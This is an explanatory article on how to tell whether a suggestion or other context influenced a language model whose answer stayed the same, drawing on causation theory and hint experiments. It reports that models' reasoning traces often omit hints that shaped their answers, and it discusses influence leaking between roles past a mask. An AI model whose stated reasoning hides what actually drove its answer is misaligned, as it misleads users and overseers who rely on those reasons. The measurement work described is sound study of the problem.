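# Detecting whether context influenced a language model whose answer did not change

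## What can it mean for context to matter when the answer stays the same?

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and "the model's answer" often means the most frequent one.

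Each prediction depends on the model's parametric memory and its input. Parametric memory is what training has stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. Context is everything in the input besides the question itself, such as a user's remark, a passage that a search tool fetched, or the output of a calculator. To produce an output, the network computes internal activations, which are long lists of numbers for every token at every layer. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of the trace goes back into the model as input, so what the model writes early can affect what it concludes later.

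People who use a language model often want to know whether a piece of context influenced its answer. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis and gets agreement would like to know whether the model reached that diagnosis independently or repeated the doctor's suggestion. The obvious check is to remove the remark, run the model again and compare the answers. A different answer, after allowing for chance, is good evidence that the remark mattered. The same answer is much harder to interpret, because the remark may have had no effect or may have had a large effect in one of several ways.

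### One question, with and without a suggestion

In a made-up example, a model picks B on a four-option multiple-choice question 96% of the time. When the user adds "I think it's B", the model picks B 99% of the time. These are true long-run rates; an experiment with only 100 runs on each side could easily produce that gap by luck. Asking whether the suggestion influenced the answer can mean at least four things.

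One possible meaning is answer dependence: without the suggestion, the final answer would have been different or much less likely. Suppose each of 100 runs with the suggestion is paired with a run that uses the same random draws but leaves the suggestion out. B is the final answer in 99 of the runs with the suggestion and 96 of the runs without it. The suggestion changed the answer to B in at least three pairs, because the count rose by three, and in at most four, because only four runs without it ended in another answer. In the other 95 or 96 runs that ended in B, the model would have picked B anyway. So if one of the 99 B answers is chosen at random, the chance that it depended on the suggestion is 3 or 4 percent.

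The question can also be about the probabilities. A rise from 96 to 99 percent is only three points, but it raises the odds from 24:1 to 99:1, a little more than fourfold, and cuts wrong answers from four in a hundred to one. If the suggestion multiplied the odds by the same factor wherever the model started, it would have moved a model from 50 percent on B to about 80. Real models may not follow this rule, but a suggestion that causes a large change in probability near 50 percent can cause a very small one near 100.

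The model may also reach the same answer by different reasoning. Without the suggestion, its trace might work through all four options before settling on B, whereas with the suggestion, the model might start from B, look for something in its favour and stop there. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Ned Hall. An engineer flips a railway switch, which sends the train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on and the train still arrives. The flip changed the train's route, but whether it also counts as a cause of the arrival depends on how one describes the railway.

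Finally, some internal state may carry the suggestion and have an effect. For example, activations at later tokens might encode that the user favours B and feed into the computation of the answer. If so, the model relied on the suggestion, meaning that its computation used the suggestion whether or not the answer depended on it. Almost any extra token changes some activation, so a claim of reliance has to name what the state affected, such as the probability of B, a line in the trace or the output of a later layer.

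Context can matter in one of these senses without mattering in another. The suggestion can reach the output only through activations, so any other kind of effect requires an internal one, but an internal effect can fade before it reaches anything a user sees. Individual answers can also depend on the context even when the probabilities are equal. For example, a suggestion that switched three runs to B and three others away from B would leave the rate at 96.

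### Switching, agreeing and resisting

Experimenters usually study the problem by planting a hint, a piece of context that points to a particular answer. Three outcomes of these experiments matter.

| Case | Answer without the hint | Hint points to | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | C | B | B |
| Agreeing | B | B | B |
| Resisting | B | C | B |

The running example is an agreeing case. If the user had written "I think it's C" and the model had still picked B, it would have been a resisting case. In both cases, the model gives the same answer with and without the hint, so a removal test detects no effect. Many hint experiments focus on switching cases for this reason.

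Random sampling makes the labels unreliable. If we compare a single run without the suggestion to a fresh run with it, the first misses B and the second gives B in 0.04 × 0.99, or 3.96 percent, of comparisons. Each of these looks like a switch to B. But two runs without the suggestion show the same pattern in 0.04 × 0.96, or 3.84 percent, of comparisons, so nearly all of the apparent switches would have appeared without the suggestion. The labels are reliable only for a model's most frequent answer over many runs, or for runs that share their random draws.

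### The but-for test

A removal test applies an old idea about causation to language models. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is something without which its effect would never have come about. Lawyers call this the but-for test, as in "but for the faulty brakes, the crash would not have happened." The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains his account. An event *e* causally depends on an actual event *c* if, had *c* not occurred, *e* would not have occurred. To judge whether this is true, we consider the possible situations without *c* that are otherwise most like the actual one.

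Lewis later adapted the test to chancy processes, which include token sampling. In these processes, *e* depends on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been "much less" without *c* than it was. The running example doesn't meet this standard, since 96 percent is not much less than 99. Even a larger gap would not settle whether the context caused a particular answer, because raising the chance of an outcome is different from causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of each without the other. Drastic surgery can lower a patient's risk of a heart attack and then cause one. A stone thrown at a bottle makes the bottle more likely to break, even if someone else's stone breaks it first.

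"Without the suggestion" is also ambiguous, because the effect of a suggestion depends on what would have replaced it. Suppose Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop without the cake, but paying for it would have left her just as ill. Some philosophers conclude that causal claims always carry a contrast, *this rather than that*. Similarly, suggesting B rather than saying nothing moves the rate by three points, while suggesting B rather than C might move it by thirty. A removal test compares the suggestion only with its absence, so its result holds only for that contrast.

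### Where the test goes blind

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have taken the counterfactual theory for granted, and that their work therefore has the theory's faults. Two of these faults are directly relevant to cases where the answer does not change.

The first concerns redundant causes. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks strike at the same moment, and either would have been enough to break it. If you take away either throw, the bottle still breaks, so by the but-for test neither throw caused the break, which can't be right. Philosophers call it overdetermination when an outcome has several causes, each sufficient alone. In an agreeing case, the two causes are the user's suggestion and the model's own memory.

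In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. Suzy throws her rock slightly before Billy throws his, and hers breaks the bottle, so his hits nothing. Only Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to automated decisions. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and refuses everyone else without checking. Alice has bad credit and is refused. The bank would also have refused her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. Because neither change alone would have altered the decision, the but-for test finds no cause, although anyone who can see the bank's procedure knows that it refused her because of her gender and never considered her credit.

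If the model in the running example still answers B after the suggestion is removed, its original answer could have come about in at least four ways. The model may have been incapable of using the suggestion. Memory and the suggestion may both have pushed it toward B, each strongly enough to produce that answer alone. The model may have used the suggestion without recalling the answer from memory. Or it may have recalled the answer and not used the suggestion, but would have used it if recall had failed. Comparing final answers cannot distinguish between these cases.

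It is unclear how often true overdetermination occurs inside language models. Mueller points out that redundancy is common in neural networks, but that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Researchers had already documented preemption, in the form of backup components that take over when others fail. Usually, several causes of one effect add up, and each leaves some measurable trace. Mueller also describes an in-between case, much like 96 against 99, in which two neurons each drive a third nearly to its ceiling, so the second adds almost nothing once the first is active. An experimenter who counts only effects above a threshold will then discard both. Puzzles built on yes-or-no causes therefore still arise for networks, even though their effects come in degrees, because experimenters apply thresholds to what they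 measure.

The second fault arises because dependence is not transitive. Each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The hiker's ducking depended on the boulder, and the hiker's survival depended on ducking. But the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived without it.

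A model that argues against a hint and rejects it is like the hiker who survives by ducking a boulder. Suppose the user suggests C, and the model writes two sentences on why C is wrong and answers B. It wrote those sentences because of the hint, and if it had seen the hint but not written them, it might have answered C. So the hint changed the reasoning, and the reasoning protected the answer. But the answer does not depend on the hint, because the model would also have answered B without it. Lewis would still have called the hint a cause of the answer, since he defined causation by chains of dependence. He defended this result for the boulder, arguing that boulders generally kill hikers but this one made the hiker duck, which saved the hiker's life. Few people find that intuitive. When a model resists a hint, it seems more useful to ask how the hint changed the reasoning trace than whether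 it caused the answer.

Mueller keeps counterfactuals despite these problems. Rival theories either move back toward relying on correlation or require something like a conserved quantity that passes from cause to effect, and it is unclear what that would be in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. Critics usually object that counterfactuals can't be observed, but researchers can observe them in a neural network. Mueller recommends varying the interventions by switching a component on where it is inactive, as well as off where it is active. Similarly, one can add the suggestion to questions where the model had been leaning toward a different answer, as well as delete it from questions the model already gets right.

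### Halpern's remedy

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the conditions under which one applies it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation by variables and by equations that fix each variable's value from the others. To ask what would have happened, one sets a variable by hand, leaves the other equations alone and recomputes. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if three things hold:

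1. Both the event and the outcome really occurred.
2. With some other variables held at chosen values, changing the event would undo the outcome. As a safeguard, holding those variables there must not disturb the outcome while the event is still in place, even if one resets any of the intermediate steps to what they actually were.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this clause, "dropping a match and sneezing" would be a cause of the fire.

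We start with a yes-or-no version of the running example. Let S be 1 if the user suggests B, K be 1 if the model's own knowledge is enough to produce B, and A be 1 if the answer is B. Either source is enough, so A = S OR K. In the example, all three are 1.

If we set S to 0 and leave K unchanged, A stays at 1, so the removal test finds no influence. If we instead hold K at 0, as though the model lacked the knowledge, the answer is B when S is 1 but not when S is 0. Under that supposition, the answer depends on the suggestion, so the suggestion is an actual cause. The same argument with S and K swapped makes the model's knowledge a cause as well, which seems right for two rocks that land together.

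When we look at probabilities, the contrast is a matter of degree. A model that knows nothing about the question and has four options picks B 25% of the time. If the suggestion multiplies the odds of B by the same factor as before, the rate rises to about 58%, a difference of 33 points instead of three. Only the assumption about what the model knows has changed. The constant factor is also an assumption, and a model that knows nothing might defer to the user far more than this.

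Halpern later tightened the rule. His modified definition lets us hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Since the model did know the answer, K has to stay at 1, and we can no longer suppose that it didn't. Under this definition, the cause is the suggestion and the knowledge together, and each is "part of" a cause.

The stricter rule handles preemption better. Suppose that the model consults its memory only when nobody has offered an answer. We add a variable R for "the model recalled the answer", with R = K and not S, and let A = S or R. In the actual run, R is 0. If we hold R at 0, as the rule permits, and set S to 0, the answer is no longer B. The suggestion is therefore a cause on its own, while the model's knowledge, which it never used, is not. The same method identifies Suzy's throw as a cause if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and Alice's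 gender as a cause if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

The verdict here depends on R, and including R was a choice. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that a claim about actual causes holds only relative to a set of variables, and they think the argument should be about which description of the situation is better. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that lightning alone or an arsonist's match alone would have started. If the variables record only whether the forest burned, lightning is just part of a cause. If they also record how the fire came about, lightning is a cause in its own right, because without it the fire would have started by a different mechanism. Someone who cares only about the letter B and someone who cares how the model reached it can therefore disagree about the suggestion's causal role without either being wrong.

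### Is that still the same situation?

An obvious objection is that the model did know the answer. If we find out what the suggestion would have done to a model that didn't know it, we learn about that model, but the question was about this one.

Halpern and Pearl ask whether it is appropriate to alter the situation in this way. They reply that the alteration uncovers a "latent dependence" which the second cause had been masking, and that their safeguard rules out alterations that interfere with the process actually at work. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, reduce the idea to a but-for test conditional on some true fact. They grant that holding variables fixed looks "ad hoc" at first, but argue that people already reason like this when they care about one path among several. For example, someone who wants to know how gender affects a loan decision through salary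 can isolate that path by holding fixed the lender's prejudices about who repays. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, adds that holding variables at their actual values keeps the imagined case as close as possible to the real one.

Dyrkolbotn's reason supports the stricter definition, though, but not the step the running example needed, setting K to 0 contrary to fact. Once such steps are allowed, the verdict also depends on how far they depart from the facts. In Dyrkolbotn's own example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions count Jane as a cause of his death, and Halpern's modified definition does not. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, the modified definition would count Jane too. A mild suggestion to a model with solid knowledge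 is like Jane's half dose. It may tip a model whose knowledge is shaky and do little for a model that has none. Dyrkolbotn would speak of causal contributions instead, which avoids having to decide how much poison makes someone a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues similarly replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score that averages over many choices of what to hold fixed.

The complaint is strongest in the fourth history above, where the model recalled B and would have used the suggestion only as a fallback. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote would have saved the drinker if the coffee had been poisoned. Because it wasn't, most people deny that the antidote saved anyone, yet the earlier definitions make it a cause of the drinker's survival. An experimenter who removes the model's knowledge, sees the model follow the suggestion, and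 concludes that the suggestion also influenced the original answer makes the same mistake as someone who credits the antidote with saving the drinker.

The safeguard in the second condition can catch the error, but only if the causal model includes a variable for whether the language model fell back on the suggestion. Let F be 1 if it did and 0 otherwise, so that F = (S and not K) and A = (K or F). In the actual run, F was 0. If we remove the knowledge, keep the suggestion, and hold F at 0, the answer is no longer B, so the condition fails and the suggestion is not a cause. This check requires knowing the value of F in the actual run, which the final answer does not show. If it shows anywhere, it is in the reasoning trace or the activations.

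## What do tests that watch only the final answer leave out?

The best-known experiments on this subject read the model's reasoning trace, but only after comparing final answers to decide which traces count. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to prompts to push models toward a particular answer, for example by attributing that answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning never mentioned the feature.

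Chen and colleagues built the version that many later researchers have copied. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), they liken it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student's written working admits to the note. They gave questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write long reasoning traces. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated option A, and another was fake metadata containing an answer. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

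1. Ask the question without a hint, and record the answer and the trace.
2. Ask it again with the hint.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the second answer differs from the first and is the one the hint pointed to.
4. For those cases only, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. Another language model, called the judge, usually does the reading.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what really shaped the answer. The usual score is the number of cases that pass step 4 divided by the number that pass step 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Young later got 75% for R1 with more explicit hints and a different judge, so the score depends a lot on how it is measured.

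Step 3 matters because a trace that doesn't mention a hint has left out something important if the hint changed the answer. The same trace may be accurate if the model would have given that answer anyway.

### Which cases drop out

Step 3 removes both agreeing and resisting cases, along with cases where the hint makes the model switch from its first answer to an answer that the hint did not suggest. Young ran twelve models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 35,856 hinted runs, and kept 10,276 of them, or 29%. The share kept ranged from 20% for the model that followed hints least to 45% for the model that followed them most. The other 25,580 runs did not count toward the faithfulness scores.

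Chance partly determines which cases survive. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes an experiment that drew 128 samples per question and notes that not every sample switches to the hinted answer. The same question can therefore pass step 3 on one run and fail it on the next.

Some experiments exclude cases where the hint agrees with the model's unaided answer. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model answers correctly unaided and only hints that point to wrong answers, so the two never match. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also uses only wrong hints, explaining that if a hint pointed to the correct answer and the model gave that answer, nobody could tell whether it came from the model's knowledge or from the hint. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem, but these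 experiments can't show whether a correct suggestion, such as the doctor's, influenced the model.

Mehta counts acknowledgements of the hint even when the model did not follow it. Across 1,908 ordinary trials with eleven models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 20.7%. But Mehta treats a trial as evidence of influence only if the model chose the hinted option.

### Correct hints

A 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment tested thirty models, ten of them from Anthropic's Claude family, with both correct and wrong hints. It counted a question only if the model's answer without the hint differed from the hinted option. Nearly every question qualifies when the hint is wrong, but when the hint is correct, only questions the model got wrong on its own qualify, and recent models get few wrong. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, correct hints left between 14 and 63 questions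 for most models, and 238 for one model that took the full set of 2,994. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, they left between 11 and 83. The rule therefore discards almost every case in which someone suggests a correct answer to a model that already knows it, and such cases must be very common when well-informed people use capable models.

Even on the few remaining questions, a model that answered wrongly the first time may answer correctly on a second try without help, which looks like following a correct hint. Chen and colleagues correct for chance switches, but they assume that such switches spread evenly over the options. Suppose a model picks the right option 70% of the time and each of three wrong options 10% of the time. It picks a wrong one, then sees a correct hint that has no effect on it. On the second run it still moves to the right option 70% of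 the time, and to each of the two other wrong options 10% of the time. A correction based on the wrong options subtracts 10 of those 70 percentage points and attributes the other 60 to the hint. These cases then count as unfaithful when the trace doesn't mention the hint, even though the hint had no effect.

To deal with this, the replication sampled five unaided answers to each of these questions and dropped every question the model ever got right, about 41% of them. This makes the remaining switches easier to attribute to the hint, but it also removes the questions the model could sometimes answer unaided, where a correct hint might have provided the remaining help it needed.

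All thirty models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, and their traces acknowledged correct hints less often. The median gap in acknowledgement was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the extra filtering. Part of the original gap may come from the judge's instructions, which counted a hint as acknowledged only if the reasoning both mentioned it and depended on it. When a hint is correct, a trace can contain both the hint and a sound derivation, and it is hard to tell which one led to the answer. When any mention counted, the gap was still 21 points.

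Two other studies with correct hints mostly fit this pattern. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) used problems without answer options and counted acknowledgements over all answers, not only those that changed. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2 Flash got 68% right unaided and 94% right when the prompt quoted a professor's correct answer. None of its traces acknowledged the professor when the quoted answer was correct, and 26% did when it was wrong. This comparison is shaky because only 35% of the outputs in the wrong-answer condition followed the required format. GPT-4o acknowledged 4% of correct hints and 2% of wrong ones.

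The Gemini result also shows roughly how many cases a removal test can't settle. If the correct hint never turned a right answer into a wrong one, 26 of the 94 points depended on it. The other 68, nearly three quarters of the correct answers, are agreeing cases. The accuracy figures would be the same whether the model ignored the professor in all of them or checked its working against the professor's answer in all of them.

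One plausible explanation for the gap is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's knowledge, so the model has to address it in the trace, while it can use a correct hint without mentioning it. If so, traces could acknowledge hints even less often in agreeing cases, where the hint and the model's knowledge match completely. Scores from wrong hints would then make traces look more informative than they are. Experiments restricted to switching cases cannot test this.

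### Did newer models stop using hints?

In the May 2025 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the same filter and wrote that the model used hints much less often than earlier models, "in some settings essentially not at all". Later system cards treated this kind of test as unworkable on recent models because those models no longer behaved in the way the test requires.

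The thirty-model replication contradicts the broader claim. Every Claude model it tested followed hints, less often than the older models but clearly more than "essentially not at all". The narrower claim about some settings is better supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a wrong suggestion from the user, but it followed a small square marking one of the options on 24% of eligible questions. The hint it followed most often was a wrong answer in what looked like leaked grading code. It also followed correct hints much more often than wrong ones, so a test with mostly wrong hints would miss much of the effect.

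Even a switching rate of zero would not have shown that models had stopped using hints, because the experiment measures only whether a hint changes the answer, and a model can use a hint without changing its answer.

### A removal test with thresholds

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) define influence by whether the answer changes, so that they can train models to report it. They run the model once with the suggestion and four times without it, then count how many of those four answers match the suggested one.

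- The suggestion is influential if the model gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four reruns matches it.
- It is non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer, or if at least three reruns match it.
- If exactly two reruns match, the case goes unscored.

Zhou and colleagues say that this measures "dependence, not internal reliance". A suggestion that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway is non-influential by definition. So is any suggestion the model resists, and rerunning the model doesn't change that. Suppose the user in the running example had written "I think it's C", and this cut the model's rate of answering B from 96% to 70%. In the 70% of runs where the model still answered B, the suggestion would count as non-influential, even though it had made B less likely.

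The following table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on trivia questions that it consistently got right or consistently got wrong without a suggestion. Each question appears once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one.

| Unaided answer | Suggestion | Final answer | Cases | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 334 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 7 | 0 |
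| Right | Wrong | Right | 277 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 64 | 37 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 28 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 114 | 58 |

The agreeing cases in the first row and the resisting cases in the third make up 611 of the 924 cases (66%), and none of them is influential. Stronger models switch even less often. Across eleven frontier models, wrong suggestions were influential in 0.6 to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions.

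The thresholds work well when a model almost always or almost never gives the suggested answer unaided. In between, the label is partly a matter of luck. If each rerun independently matches with probability *p*, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each label once the model has given the suggested answer:

| Rate of suggested answer unaided | Influential | Unscored | Non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|
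| 25% | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 70% | 8% | 26% | 65% |
| 96% | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

None of these numbers depends on how strongly the suggestion influenced the model. In the 70% row, if the suggestion made the model give that answer every time, three in ten of its answers would depend on the suggestion, but the most likely label would still be non-influential. The rule can also make the opposite error. If a model guesses among four options and the suggestion has no effect, it will pick the suggested option a quarter of the time by chance, and the rule will call the suggestion influential in 74% of those cases. The *CRoS* evaluation uses open-ended questions partly to avoid such chance matches.

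The middle rows seem to be rare in practice, at least for short factual questions. For most models, 1 to 6% of cases went unscored. When Zhou and colleagues simulated fresh sets of four reruns, 97 to 98% of labels stayed the same, and about 95% did among answers that agreed with the suggestion. They reached the same conclusions with a stricter rule, which requires no matches for "influential" and four for "non-influential". So the labels are mostly reliable as measurements of answer dependence, but it remains unclear what "non-influential" covers.

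For one set of questions, Zhou and colleagues drew eight answers with the suggestion and eight without it. The suggestion raised the rate of the suggested answer by an average of more than 80 percentage points in influential cases and 7 to 9 points in non-influential cases. The smaller average could reflect a weak effect on many questions or a strong effect on a few, some of which may be mislabeled. Either way, suggestions had some effect in the non-influential group.

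In one case, the model did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" in a trivia question and went along with a search result in the prompt. Three of the four reruns without the search result gave the same answer, so the search result was labelled non-influential. But annotators who read the trace noticed that the model had deferred to it. The reruns show what the model usually does, which may differ from what it did this time.

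### The cost of finding a small shift

An obvious fix is to run the model more often and compare the rates directly. This gets expensive when the model is already close to certain. For the usual standard of a 5% risk of false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

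Telling 96% from 99% takes 7.84 × 0.0483 / 0.0009, or about 420 runs with the suggestion and another 420 without it. Telling 50% from 80% takes only 36 runs per condition, although the odds rise about fourfold in both cases. Detecting the same change in the odds therefore takes more than ten times as many runs when the model was already confident.

Four reruns are far too few to detect a difference this small. A model that answers B 96% of the time gives B on all four reruns 85% of the time, and a model at 99% does so 96% of the time. Repeating the full comparison for 500 questions would take more than 400,000 runs, each of which may include a long reasoning trace.

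Experimenters need far fewer runs per question if they pool results across questions. If the rates are similar across questions, about 420 questions with one run in each condition are enough to detect an average shift from 96% to 99%. But the pooled result can only show that, across the whole set, suggestions tend to make the model slightly more likely to agree. It can't show which of the agreeing answers, if any, the suggestion influenced.

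### Why measure answer changes at all?

Still, answer dependence is often the right thing to measure. The doctor in the first section wanted to know whether the model's agreement was independent. Zhou and colleagues explain that the agreement is independent support for the doctor's view if the model would have given the diagnosis anyway, but adds no evidence if the model agrees only because of the suggestion. A shift from 96% to 99% barely affects this judgement, so a doctor who only wants a second opinion can reasonably ignore it. A doctor who plans to rely on the model's stated reasons has more cause to worry, because the suggestion may have determined which reasons the model looked for.

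The criterion is also clear and takes little computation to apply. It requires no access to the model's activations and no interpretation of its reasoning, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models. People who disagree about what "influence" means can still agree on whether the answer changed. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, a single extra run without the suggestion reproduced the four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing scores 0.50.) They note that the figure is optimistic because the extra run was one of the four that produced the label.

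The test is harder to apply outside simple question answering. Deleting a user's suggestion leaves the question intact, but deleting a system prompt, an earlier part of a conversation, or a tool result that an agent has already acted on may change the task. The number of runs also grows with the amount of context, because each piece needs its own reruns. Zhou and colleagues' scheme takes eight extra runs per answer for two pieces. If two pieces matter only jointly, the experimenter has to test combinations as well.

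## Does the context shift the model's probabilities more than a mere rewording would?

Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can read the probability of each possible next token directly, instead of estimating it from hundreds of sampled answers. Suppose the model in the running example answers with a single letter and writes no reasoning first. One pass through the network gives 96% for B without the suggestion, and another gives 99% with it. The same comparison takes about 840 runs when only sampled answers are available.

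These readings contain no sampling error, so even a tiny difference is real. But nearly any edit to the input produces a tiny difference, which makes it hard to tell whether the probabilities moved because of the suggestion's content or only because the input contained extra words.

### Scoring a fixed text

Fixed-text scoring applies the same idea to text of any length. The experimenter picks a text, such as a letter, a full answer or an answer with its reasons, and feeds it to the model as though the model had written it. At each token, the experimenter records how probable the model found that token given everything before it. Scoring the text again without the context gives a second set of probabilities. For a text *y* of *n* tokens, the difference per token is

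Δ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [log *p*(*y*ᵢ | context, question, earlier tokens of *y*) − log *p*(*y*ᵢ | question, earlier tokens of *y*)]

A positive Δ means the context made the text more likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. Dividing by *n* makes long and short texts comparable, but it can hide an effect concentrated in a few tokens. A shift of two nats on one token in a hundred averages to only 0.02 nats per token.

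Δ covers only the tokens in the chosen text. To compare everything the model might have written at a given position, researchers use the KL divergence. If *P* is the distribution over next tokens with the context and *Q* the distribution without it, then

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)]

where *v* runs over all possible tokens. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which uses the formula to detect machine-written text, interprets it as the gain in log-probability that one should expect from restoring the context, if the next token comes from *P*. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, apply it to answers and call the result a context's persuasion score. A score of zero means that the context left the distribution as it was.

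Suppose the model wrote the fixed text with the context in place. Over many such texts, the average total difference in log-likelihood equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts, which is positive for any edit that changes the distribution at all. Even deleting a comma would make the model's own text slightly less likely on average. A positive score therefore can't show by itself that the content of the context mattered.

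Choosing which text to score is harder when the model writes a reasoning trace. Scoring the answer letter immediately after the question measures what the model would answer without reasoning. Scoring it after a fixed trace misses any influence that works by changing the trace's wording.

### Log-probability or log-odds?

The choice of scale matters a great deal when the model is already confident. The table compares the running example with one in which the model starts at 50% and its odds rise by the same factor.

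| Measure | 96% to 99% | 50% to 80.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 3 points | 30.5 points |
| Change in log-probability | 0.03 nats | 0.48 nats |
| KL divergence, with ‖ without | 0.017 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Change in log-odds | 1.42 nats | 1.42 nats |

The log-odds of B, log [*p* / (1 − *p*)], are 3.18 at 96% and 4.60 at 99%. On the log-probability scale, the same rise is only 0.03 nats. A researcher could easily dismiss that gain, although it is three quarters of the largest possible, since going from 96% to 100% would add only 0.04 nats.

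Log-odds also have a theoretical advantage. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds of a hypothesis wherever they started. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the examples in a prompt as such evidence. As the number of examples grew, the probability of the corresponding behaviour followed the S-shaped curve that the model predicts, with each example adding less evidence than the one before. Whether a user's suggestion works like another example is an open question, but the S-shape is at least a reason to avoid comparing raw probabilities near the top of the curve.

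Log-odds can mislead by making a small change in probability look large. A rise from 99.99% to 99.999% adds 2.3 nats to the log-odds but changes only nine answers in 100,000. Reporting the probabilities alongside the log-odds is safest.

The KL divergence gives the size of a change but not which answer gained, as Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* Their alternative measures how much closer the context brings the model's distribution to a chosen target. In its simplest form, this is the change in the target's probability. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement. Some of the statements scored high even though the model didn't adopt the false answer. Similarly, in the earlier resisting case, "I think it's C" cut the rate of B from 96% to 70%, lowering its log-odds by 2.3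 nats, but B remained the most common answer.

### Swapping a private block of reasoning

*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) used fixed-text scoring on a problem much like an agreeing case. One 7-billion-parameter model plays two roles. A proposer reasons privately and then makes a public statement, and a verifier reads the statement, reasons privately and responds. In a masked version, the verifier's tokens cannot draw on the activations at the proposer's private tokens. If the verifier then writes the same equation as the proposer, it may have worked it out itself or picked up something from the proposer's private reasoning.

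Lorup began with simpler tests. Counting shared four-word sequences flagged 84% of cases in the masked version, because two roles solving the same problem write the same formulas. Ignoring sequences that had already appeared in the prompt or the public statements flagged 64% without the mask and 54% with it, too small a gap to rely on. Planting random strings or absurd claims in the private reasoning and checking whether the verifier repeated them flagged 0% in both versions, since the verifier didn't repeat them even when it could see them.

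The likelihood test replaces the proposer's private block with a donor block from another sample and keeps the public statement and the verifier's text fixed. A case counts as influence if the verifier's text is more likely after the original block than after the donor block. This happened in 54.4% of cases without the mask and 13.6% with it, with average shifts of 0.068 and 0.022 nats per token.

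Some of the early signal was an artifact of donor length. A donor of a different length moves every later token to a new position, and with the model's position encoding (rotary position embedding), this can change probabilities even when the verifier cannot read the block. The largest shifts came from donors whose lengths differed greatly from the originals, so Lorup switched to donors with the same number of tokens. Influence from verifier to proposer fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, but influence from proposer to verifier rose from 22.2% to 25.3%. With 99 valid traces, each change amounts to about three cases, and the pooled rate stayed at 13.6%. Position distorted individual scores, but it doesn't explain why influence got past the mask.

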